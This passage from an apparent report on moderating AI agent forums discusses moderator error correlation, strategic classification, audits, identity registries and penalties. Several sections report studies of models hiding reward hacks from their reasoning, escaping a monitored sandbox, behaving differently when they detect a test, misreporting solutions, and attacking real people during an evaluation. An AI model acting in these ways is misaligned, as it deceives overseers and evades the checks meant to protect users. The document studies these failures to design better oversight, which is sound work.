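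A moderator can also side with an agent without trying to protect it. Hall and Thompson quote a warning from METR that its AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose log it was reading. An agent's log is full of its reasons for what it did, and a reviewer that accepts those reasons will find little to report. Forum posts usually contain less self-justification, but an agent provides plenty of it when answering a moderator's questions.

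### Would a different moderator help?

Choosing a moderator from another developer should reduce any preference for the moderator's own model family, but it has less effect on shared mistakes. The table compares error correlations within and across developers or model families. It also shows the share of harmful posts that two moderators would both miss if each missed 10%. One set of figures comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops that used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges.

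| Source | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different family | Both miss, same family | Both miss, different family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 | 4.6% | 4.8% |

The gap in *SynthAVE* may be larger because its same-family pairs can include the same model with two different prompts. In the other two studies, whether two models came from the same developer made almost no difference. Each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

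A different brand doesn't guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. A platform therefore has to measure how often its moderator and the agents it judges make the same mistakes on the platform's own posts.

A platform could also use a whole panel of models. Statisticians express the value of a panel as its effective number of independent votes,

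*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is their average error correlation. Kohli's nine judges have the statistical value of about 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges a platform added, the number could never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, and weighting their votes by accuracy barely helped.

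Whether a panel beats its best member depends on how unequal the members are. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than any judge alone. In Kohli's second data set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84.2% of the time, but weaker judges outvoted it often enough to bring the panel down to 77.7%. A platform that knows which model is best on its own posts might do better to rely on that model alone.

Disagreement within a panel is still a good reason to look at a post again. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong, while these were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts.

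A small specialised classifier might add more independence than another large model. The nearest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who compared leading models with small, general-purpose open ones and found an average error correlation of just 0.07. When two moderators miss different shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ of harmful posts, both miss

*P* = *q*₁*q*₂ + *r*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)).

Suppose a large moderator misses 10% and a small classifier misses 35%, roughly the share that Llama Guard 3 missed on the *Safety-Flag* benchmark. If their errors had a correlation of 0.07, both would miss 4.5%. If the large moderator were instead paired with another that also misses 10%, both would miss 6.4% at a correlation of 0.6, but only 3.7% at 0.3. The small classifier can therefore be the better partner, despite being much worse on its own, if the large models' errors are correlated enough.

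But a bad classifier can also have a low correlation with other moderators. A coin flip has zero correlation with any of them, and using one to flag additional posts would cut the large moderator's misses from 10% to 5% while also flagging half of all harmless posts. The small models in this comparison were right only 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so much of their independence may be noise. Adding them to six leading models raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 on the general data set, but the combined panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On the harder safety data, the combined panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Before adding a small classifier, a platform should check how many harmful posts it catches that the main moderator misses, and how many new false flags it raises.

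Checks that don't use a language model are more reliably independent of the agents they judge. A program that searches for mbc-20 code will find it however persuasive the surrounding text is. Software could compare the web address in the offer of free Claude access on Moltbook with a list of known providers. In METR's data, the AI monitor missed an agent slowing the clock that its scoring program used, but comparing that clock with one the agent couldn't alter would have exposed the trick.

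But each such check covers only what its designer thought of. A list of addresses won't detect an agent that subtly promotes its operator's exchange. Detecting posts like that still requires language models, and those are also the posts on which two models are most likely to make the same mistake.

### The case for a similar moderator

A moderator that resembles the agents may also have advantages. It may recognise their habits of phrasing, understand shorthand that another model would misread, and better predict which text they would follow as an instruction. If so, it could make fewer mistakes overall, even if it shared more of them with the agents.

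Accuracy can matter more than independence. Two judges that are each right 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on 4.8% of items. Two small judges that are each right 66% of the time are both wrong on 16%, even with an error correlation of only 0.2. A platform whose agents run on one of the best models shouldn't switch to a much weaker moderator just so that the moderator and the agents run on different models.

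But this is an argument for a capable moderator rather than a similar one. In the coding tests by Khullar and colleagues, models judging their own work in a new conversation distinguished working from broken code 99% of the time, so familiarity did no visible harm. A model judging another developer's code also scored 99%. Both scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have revealed an advantage for familiarity if there was one.

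Some evidence from training points the other way. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, using twelve pairs of models and fifteen language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy. This only suggests that differences between a supervisor and the model it supervises can be useful, because the study tested training rather than moderation and its models had at most 9 billion parameters.

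In a direct test, several models would write forum posts, the same models would moderate all of them, and people would label which posts were harmful. If familiarity helps, each moderator should catch more of the harmful posts written by its own model than other equally accurate moderators do, at the same false positive rate. The posts would need to include scams that the writing agents had passed on without recognising them as scams, because a shared blind spot should do the most damage there.

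## What changes when agents know how they are judged?

A moderator's blind spot does limited damage until someone finds it, and an operator whose posts keep getting removed has a reason to look. An agent may also answer differently if it knows a moderator is questioning it. A moderator that caught 80% of harmful posts last month may therefore catch far fewer this month, even if the platform hasn't changed it.

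### Three ways to adapt

Operators can adapt by rewriting their agents' instructions. Suppose Moltbook removes an agent's posts about its operator's cryptocurrency exchange. The operator can make the next posts read differently by editing the instructions, without changing the agent's model. The agent may not know that a moderator exists. An operator with 88 agents can update all of them within minutes, so it would be a warning sign if many accounts changed style together soon after a removal.

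An agent can also adjust by itself during a conversation. When Bot-Mod questions it, for example, it may write something it wouldn't have written to another member. The adjustment usually ends with the conversation, unless the agent saves what it learned to its memory files.

Bans select for agents the moderator tends to miss, even if nobody knows anything about the moderator. Suppose 90% of scam agents write in a common style, which the moderator catches 90% of the time, and 10% write in a rare style, which it catches 30% of the time. Overall, it catches 84% of scam agents. If operators replace every banned agent with a copy of a surviving one, the rare style's share rises to 44% after one round of bans and 84% after two. The moderator's overall catch rate falls to 64% and then to 39%, although no individual agent has changed its behaviour.

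Training can do something similar inside a single model, because it strengthens whatever earns a reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with it became 61% less common. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

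If those features track the number of hacks, the model mentioned about 10% fewer hacks while the total rose by 26%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. A forum doesn't train its members' models, but a developer that trains on the posts a forum leaves up shows its model only what got past the moderator.

When agents don't adapt to a moderator's verdicts, a moderator that misreads sarcasm keeps misreading roughly the same share of sarcastic posts, so a platform can measure that share and correct for it. Once agents learn what the moderator misses, they change their harmful posts so that it misses them too, and the old measurement is no longer valid.

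Such adaptation can look like a drop in harmful posts. In the earlier example of a forum with 100,000 posts, a moderator with a recall of 80% raised 5,750 flags. If adaptation cuts its recall to 40%, it raises 5,350 flags and three times as many harmful posts get through, although the share of posts that are harmful is still 1%. A platform that still assumed a recall of 80% would estimate that this share had fallen to 0.47%.

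### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after the paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper's introductory example is a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents can buy books that nobody reads, and the number stops predicting how well pupils will do.

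The model is a game with two players. Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which gives every input either 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has an input *x* and can change it to some other input *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant chooses the *y* that maximises

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Moving from rejection to acceptance adds 2 to Contestant's payoff, so Contestant alters its input to gain acceptance whenever the alteration subtracts less than 2. Jury wants its verdict on the altered input to match the truth about the original, so it has to choose a classifier that will still work after everyone has responded to it.

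Suppose a forum's moderator gives each post a score from 0 to 1 and removes those above 0.5. Publication is worth 1 to the author, but each 0.1 reduction in the score lowers that value by 0.5, perhaps because a vaguer advertisement attracts fewer buyers. An author will therefore lower a score by up to 0.2 to get published, so posts that originally scored up to 0.7 can avoid removal.

The platform could respond by lowering the threshold to 0.3. The author of a post that started above 0.5 would then have to lower its score by more than 0.2, and publication isn't worth that large a change. But the platform would also remove harmless posts scoring between 0.3 and 0.5, unless their authors adapted too. The table assumes that all posts above 0.5 are harmful and all others harmless, with 40 harmful posts between 0.5 and 0.7 and 600 harmless ones between 0.3 and 0.5.

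| Threshold | Who adapts | Harmful posts left up | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Authors of harmful posts | 40 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Authors of harmful posts | 0 | 600 |
| 0.3 | Everyone | 0 | 0 |

In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, everyone adapts, so the stricter threshold restores perfect accuracy. But harmless authors still give up half the value of publication on average, if their posts are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5. On a real forum, many of them wouldn't know about the threshold, and the platform would remove 15 harmless posts for every additional harmful post it caught.

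The effort needed to change a post matters more than the threshold. If lowering the score by one unit took an effort of 1 instead of 5, an author could bring any post under either threshold. Language models can reword a post with almost no effort, so a score that depends on wording gives little protection against a determined operator.

Some changes would still make a post less useful to its author, though. The offer of free Claude access on Moltbook, however politely phrased, would have been useless to the agent that posted it without the web address. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, a nearly optimal classifier ignores whatever agents can change without losing anything. It ranks inputs by how hard they are to reach and accepts everything above a cutoff. A spam filter of this kind would rank posts by how much a spammer would have to give up to write them.

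They tried this on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers lose revenue if they remove links or phone numbers, but can add words for a tenth of the cost. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when spammers altered their reviews only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing real responses, and they describe their cost figures as rather arbitrary.

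The model also assumes that authors know the classifier and respond to it as well as they can. Most agents on Moltbook never return to their own threads, so adaptation there probably comes mainly from the few operators who gain from it. But those operators may also run the most accounts.

### How much accuracy moderators lose

*UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study in which an AI monitor missed at most 0.5% of an agent's successful sabotage in standard tests, but up to 23% when the attacks were better prepared. The monitor was the same in both cases, so its low miss rate in the standard tests mostly reflected how little the attackers had tried. In the Bot-Mod tests, even a simple instruction to appear innocent lowered the AI judge's recall.

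Newer agents may also be harder to catch. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests of models, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives detailed figures. In one experiment, agents tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A forum moderator similarly sees only what agents post.

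In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

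The experiment measured what a model can do when asked, not how often agents would try this unprompted. It suggests that a platform should retest its moderator when its members move to a newer model, even if the moderator and the rules stay the same.

### Models that notice tests

In 96% of runs in another of AISI's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

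The 96% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was sure it was in a test, or that it changed its behaviour. A model that wondered about tests just as often in ordinary use couldn't tell tests from ordinary use. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators examined the model's internal activity during the audits, and a judge rated whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

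It isn't obvious whether agents behave better or worse when they know how they are judged. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests measured how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated didn't change its results significantly, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, and the direction depended on whether the stated objective was correct.

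This suggests that an agent's idea of what the judge wants matters more than its awareness of a judge. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that added one line saying the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the share only from 57% to 53%. This may still agree with the earlier result, because the line hinted at the objective as well as revealing a judge. An agent told that somebody is measuring its behaviour can guess that shortcuts count against it.

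The experiment used a honeypot, a staged scenario that tempts a model to misbehave, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a flawed programming task that wasn't a honeypot. In some of the flagged honeypot runs, it also described its solution using numbers that didn't match its code. The descriptions were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the graders' flags were false alarms. A human moderator who reads an agent's explanation before checking what it did could make the same mistake.

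If agents behave better when they know they are being watched, good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a fifth of the agents on a forum misbehave in 34% of opportunities when they don't know they are being watched and 7% when they do, while the rest never misbehave. A platform watches one agent through ten opportunities and sees no misbehaviour. If the agent knew it was being watched, the probability that it belongs to the bad fifth falls from 20% to about 11%. If it didn't know, the probability falls to about 0.4%.

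Bad behaviour is informative even when an agent thinks it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning includes a suspicion that nothing is real. So an agent caught running a scam on a forum shouldn't escape a penalty by saying it thought the forum was a test.

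Experts still disagree about how much honeypots reveal, according to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 25 of them. The paper nevertheless concludes that models adjusting to tests already threatens the validity of some audits. A platform can partly avoid the dispute by judging agents on their real posts. An agent writing to other members has less reason to suspect a test than one in a staged conversation, although a model that suspects tests everywhere may suspect the forum too.

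### Published rules and secret ones

Hardt and colleagues object to secrecy as a defence because details of a classifier can leak, and outsiders can often work them out from its decisions. Agent forums produce many decisions, and an operator with 88 agents sees what happens to all their posts, while an ordinary member sees a few removals and may never learn the reason for them. Secrecy therefore hinders honest members more than the operators it is meant to stop. In the table above, the members who wrote the 600 harmless posts could have kept them up by rewording them, but only if they had known about the threshold.

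Agents that mean no harm also benefit from knowing the rules. The models that Hsu and Arnesen tested did better when they had the correct objective, and the gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often stated an incorrect objective. An agent on Moltbook that wrongly guesses what the moderator wants could break a rule it would have followed if it had known about it.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the signals a moderator uses than for the rules it enforces. A moderator can safely publish the rule "Don't ask other agents for their passwords", because the only way to comply is to stop asking. But if it reveals that it checks posts from accounts less than a day old, scammers can avoid the check by waiting, while honest members gain little from knowing about it.

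*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) builds this distinction into a model of loan applications. An applicant can reach the required score by earning a credential, which makes the applicant better qualified, or by overstating assets, which doesn't. A platform can safely publish a rule to the extent that the easiest way to satisfy it is to do what the platform wants.

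A platform could publish its rules with examples and tell authors which rule a removed post broke, while keeping confidential the score, the threshold and which posts it selects for closer checks. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may be necessary in some cases. But secrecy will probably work only for a while, so a platform shouldn't depend on a signal that would become useless if it leaked.

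### Changing the questions

If agents prepare for a moderator's questions, the moderator can ask different ones. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper with an OpenAI contact address, found that follow-up questions make models easier to monitor when the monitor also reads the reasoning behind the answers. A company can read the reasoning of agents on its own servers, but a forum moderator sees only the answers and may lose some of the benefit.

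Even agents' written reasoning may become less useful. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of it once they knew a monitor was watching. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out material when instructed to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

Unfamiliar questions can also hurt honest agents, which may guess wrongly at what the moderator is looking for and answer poorly. So each new question can change the false positive rate as well as the recall. A platform could write a large pool of questions, test them on agents with known aims, and draw a few at random for each case. It would then know the pool's average error rates, and an operator would have to prepare an agent for every question in the pool.

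New questions work only if they make it harder to imitate an honest agent, for example by asking about details that a dishonest agent would have to invent and keep consistent.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the platform has a person or an independent tool thoroughly check a random sample of the posts that its moderator has passed. The operator can't avoid an audit by making a post look harmless to the moderator, because the selection doesn't depend on the moderator's score.

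Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add such audits to strategic classification. If the audit detects a fake with probability *p*, and Δ is the difference between getting accepted and getting caught, faking carries an expected loss of *p*Δ. The audit deters the fake when

*p*Δ ≥ *D*,

where *D* is what the applicant gains by faking instead of taking the best honest option.

In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate assets at a cost of 0.2, plus a loss of Δ = 2 if an audit detects it. If audits detect 5% of fakes, overstating assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant overstates them. If audits detect 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. The two options have the same expected cost when audits detect 20% of fakes.

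On the imaginary forum, disguising a post that scores 0.6 costs 0.5 and gains publication worth 1, so *D* is 0.5. If an author who is caught loses publication and receives a penalty worth another 1, Δ is 2 and the platform has to detect 25% of disguised posts. If disguise is free, *D* rises to 1 and the platform has to detect 50%. If disguise is free and there is no penalty, it has to detect all of them. A penalty that doesn't harm the operator, such as the loss of an account it can replace, is equivalent to no penalty.

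Auditing at such rates takes a lot of work. At Moltbook's volume in early March, auditing a quarter of all posts would mean about 4,400 thorough checks a day, and more if the auditors missed anything. A platform could concentrate its audits on posts that could profit their authors, but authors would have an incentive to make their posts look unprofitable.

Audits can deter gaming, but they also produce false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the overall benefit is greatest when the audit rate is just high enough to deter gaming. Above that rate, audits accuse more honest authors without deterring anyone else. When authors differ in how much they lose by getting caught, the best single audit rate still leaves some of them gaming, so a platform that finds disguised posts hasn't necessarily set its rate too low.

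A much smaller audit can still reveal whether the moderator is losing accuracy, provided the auditor catches the harmful posts the moderator misses. In the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 posts the moderator had passed would contain about two harmful ones at a recall of 80% and about six at 40%. If recall were still 80%, six or more would turn up by chance only about 2% of the time, so a platform that found that many would know that the fall in flags was a bad sign.

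Companies that run their own agents can do the same with internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitors.

### Retraining the moderator

Once a platform finds posts that its moderator misses, it can train the moderator on them, but it has to repeat this each time authors adapt. Suppose it notices harmful posts clustering just below the threshold of 0.5 and lowers the threshold to 0.45. Authors can still revise posts that originally scored up to 0.65 to get under it. If the platform lowers the threshold by 0.05 each time, it needs four rounds to reach 0.3, a value it could have calculated at the start if it had known how much authors could lower their posts' scores.

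A real moderator uses far more than one score, and repeated retraining may not settle on a useful classifier. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard for general cost functions, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no fast method can always find even a locally optimal classifier, one that no small change would improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. These results concern the hardest cases, so retraining may still work well on an ordinary forum, but a platform can't assume that enough retraining will produce a moderator that nobody can get around.

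A moderator trained on its own past verdicts learns nothing from the posts it missed, because its records label them harmless. Random audits supply the missing examples, but slowly. Members' complaints could supply more if someone checks them before training.

Each retrained version also needs new measurements of recall and the false positive rate, preferably on three sets of posts. Old posts with known answers would show whether the moderator now gets wrong what it used to get right, and recent audited posts would show whether it catches what authors do now. Harmless posts that resemble the newly caught scams would show how many honest authors it wrongly flags because of the retraining.

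## Which rules and penalties work on AI agents?

Removing a scam post doesn't stop the agent from posting another. To prevent that, a platform needs a penalty that changes what the agent can do or what its operator wants it to do. Penalties work on people partly because people hate losing money, status and companionship. But nobody has shown that an agent minds losing anything, and its operator can restart it under a new name within minutes.

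*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) compares agents to boats fishing in waters without a harbourmaster. A hundred boats hear that whales are nearby, and 90 turn back. The other ten come home with a catch, which gives the 90 a reason to sail on next time. Agents that follow the rules could lose out in the same way wherever others gain by breaking them.

### What a penalty does to an agent

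| Penalty | Effect on the agent | Effect on the operator | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Can't post from that account | Loses the account and its history | Open a new account |
| Rate limit | Posts less often | Reaches fewer readers | Run more accounts |
| Lower reputation score | None, unless it reads the score | Other agents may refuse to deal with it | Start again with a clean record |
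| Fine | None, unless it reads the notice | Loses money, if the platform can collect it | Leave without paying |

Bans and rate limits restrict what an agent can do, so they work whatever the agent was trying to do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists other penalties of this kind, such as cutting off an agent's access to shared memory or letting it deal with only a few other agents. A rate limit also restrains agents that nobody has caught yet, but an operator can get around it by running many agents. Moltbook limits each agent to three posts in its first 24 hours, so an operator with 88 new agents could still publish 264 posts.

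A warning can influence a language model only through the text the model reads. A warning on a page the agent never opens won't change the agent's next post. If the agent saves the warning to its memory file, the warning may affect every later post until the operator deletes it.

Other penalties fall on the operator, who can rewrite the agent's instructions or shut it down. An operator who loses money has a reason to do this even if the loss itself has no effect on the agent.

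### When breaking a rule pays

The condition that decides whether random audits deter disguised posts applies to any penalty. Breaking a rule pays when

*G* > *p* × *L*,

where *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of detection and *L* the loss that follows detection. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, apply the same condition to companies that collude, with the extra profit from colluding as *G*.

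Suppose a scam post earns its operator $0.50. The moderator detects 80% of such posts and bans the accounts behind them, but a new account costs only $0.10. The expected loss is 0.8 × $0.10 = $0.08, so the operator makes an average profit of $0.42 per post.

| Chance of detection | Cost of a new account | Expected loss | Average profit per scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.10 | $0.08 | $0.42 |
| 100% | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
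| 80% | $0.65 | $0.52 | −$0.02 |
| 50% | $1.10 | $0.55 | −$0.05 |

Even a perfect moderator would lower the operator's profit by only two cents, because the operator can lose at most a ten-cent account. If new accounts cost $1.10, scams would be unprofitable even if the moderator missed half of them. A platform in this position should therefore work on identity before detection.

This assumes that the operator keeps the $0.50 even if the moderator catches the post, for instance because other agents read it first. If the platform holds each post until the moderator has checked it, a scam that gets caught earns nothing. The average profit is then 0.2 × $0.50 − 0.8 × $0.10 = $0.02, and raising detection from 80% to 84% turns it into a loss. Better detection can therefore still make scams unprofitable on a platform that checks posts before publishing them.

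Charging for accounts also has limits. A stolen password might be worth $500. If 80% of thefts are detected, an account would have to cost $625 to deter them, which is more than any open forum could charge.

When one agent breaks a rule, the platform could instead ban every agent with the same owner. An operator with 88 agents would have to pay $8.80 to replace them, an expected loss of $7.04, which is enough to deter a $0.50 scam by one of them. But if all 88 posted the scam before the platform acted, the operator would earn $44. The platform also has to know which agents have the same owner.

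### Tying agents to their owners

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent. The identifier could link to earlier incidents and to any instance that created the current one, so a copy made by a misbehaving agent could be traced to the original's record.

This works only if nobody can alter an ID on its way to the forum, forge one in a trusted issuer's name or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures help prevent forgery. The forum also has to trust the issuer, because an operator who issued IDs for its own agents could leave out their past offences.

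Repeat offenders are also hard to identify among AI agents. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who responds to a penalty on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1" with 1% of its parameters changed. Nobody has settled how much of a model has to change before it counts as a new agent. The operator of an OpenClaw agent can keep the same model and copy the agent's instructions to a new account. Recording offences under the owner's name avoids this problem.

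Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a way to link AI agents to their owners without publishing the owners' names. An agent's owner registers with a third party, which issues a pseudonymous identifier that works like a licence plate. Anyone dealing with the agent can ignore the identifier, check that it exists or ask the registry for more information. The registry could hold sensitive details in escrow and release them through a legal process if the agent caused harm.

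To enforce a ban, a forum would only need to know whether a new agent has the same owner as a banned one. The registry could answer yes or no without naming the owner. An owner could still pay somebody else to register the next agent, but if that cost $5, the expected loss in the example would rise from $0.08 to $4.

A registry would also record who runs which agents, and hackers might steal that information or governments might demand it. Chan and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains an owner's identity can pass it on. Hadfield and colleagues add that people may face extra checks to prove they aren't agents. A strict requirement would exclude hobbyists who don't want to register and people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a dissident whose agent posts about their government.

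Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that services admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a rate limit. A rate limit would let a forum stay open to these agents while capping what each anonymous account can earn. An operator could get around the cap by opening more accounts, so the forum would also need a combined limit for all unidentified agents. Spammers could then use up the allowance they share with honest agents.

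Identity systems for AI agents are at an early stage. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* calls Estonia's 2026 plan the first concrete government proposal of its kind. Forkast (2026) reports that no standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026. Drake's draft *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026) ties identity to hardware, so creating thousands of fake agents might require thousands of devices. The IETF's draft *AGTP-IDENTIFIERS* (2026) gives each agent a permanent ID and an owner ID. Each record of the agent's activity includes a code calculated from the previous record, so anyone checking the chain would notice a change to a record in the middle.

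### Making the operator pay

Legal liability can cost an operator far more than losing an account. Moltbook's terms already make users responsible for their agents, but a victim still has to find the operator, prove the harm and collect the money. If only one scam in a thousand led to a successful claim, each claim would have to cost the operator more than $500 to deter a scam that earns $0.50.

Some legislators are considering whether agents should be able to sue and be sued. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a type of company that people would own and agents would run, and that Delaware has introduced a similar proposal. Such a company could make contracts and pay damages. But Hadfield and colleagues note that existing law can already hold people and companies responsible for agents, and that operators could use the new companies to avoid liability.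 For example, a company with $20 would lose at most $20 to a $500 claim. If one in a thousand of its scams led to a successful claim, its expected loss would be two cents per scam.

Liability can also be unfair to operators. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators may not be able to tell which agent or training choice caused a harmful result, so an organisation could be penalised for behaviour it never programmed. An agent may also break a rule because of a prompt injection. The operator didn't choose that outcome, but may have made it worse by giving the agent access to passwords it didn't need. Holding operators liable for such carelessness, but not for every successful attack, would give them a reason to limit what their agents can access.

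### Do models respond to punishment?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would punish each other to keep a group cooperating. Seven copies of a model played a 15-round game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put any number into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group.

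If all seven agents contribute everything, they all do better than if nobody does. But each agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of every token it contributes, so an agent that keeps its 20 tokens ends up with about 15.4 more than if it had contributed them, while the others get less.

Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to either give another agent one token or take three away. If six agents each spent one token to punish a free rider, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained.

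| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with penalties | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The figure for people's choice of group comes from the final rounds, after many had switched groups. Both people and Llama contributed heavily, but Llama hardly ever punished anyone. The threat of punishment may have led Llama to contribute, or Llama may have contributed regardless. Having penalties available doesn't seem to be enough, since all the o3-mini agents joined the group with penalties and still contributed only about half their tokens.

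Punishment can also do more harm than the behaviour it targets. When the agents ran on o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, their contributions should have given each of them about 47.5 tokens per round, but they averaged 37.0, apparently because of punishments. Each would have received 40 if nobody had contributed or punished. This was a single run, so it may not be typical.

The title refers to the finding that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than the others. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently. Also, in the game only the players can punish each other, whereas a forum can use software to penalise agents without any member having to give up resources.

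Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties of that sort. Two simulated companies, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. They could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each taking over one product. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three sets of rules, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Rules | Simulations with severe collusion |
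|---|---|
| None | 45 of 90 (50.0%) |
| Written ban in the prompt | 40 of 90 (44.4%) |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5 of 90 (5.6%) |

The small difference between no rules and a written ban could easily be chance. In the simulations with penalties, a program searched public market data for signs of collusion, such as one company dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fined the company 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspended it temporarily.

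The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 suspensions because the collusion hadn't lasted long enough. Companies could regain good standing, since warnings expired and two rounds of better behaviour earned a credit that could reduce a fine.

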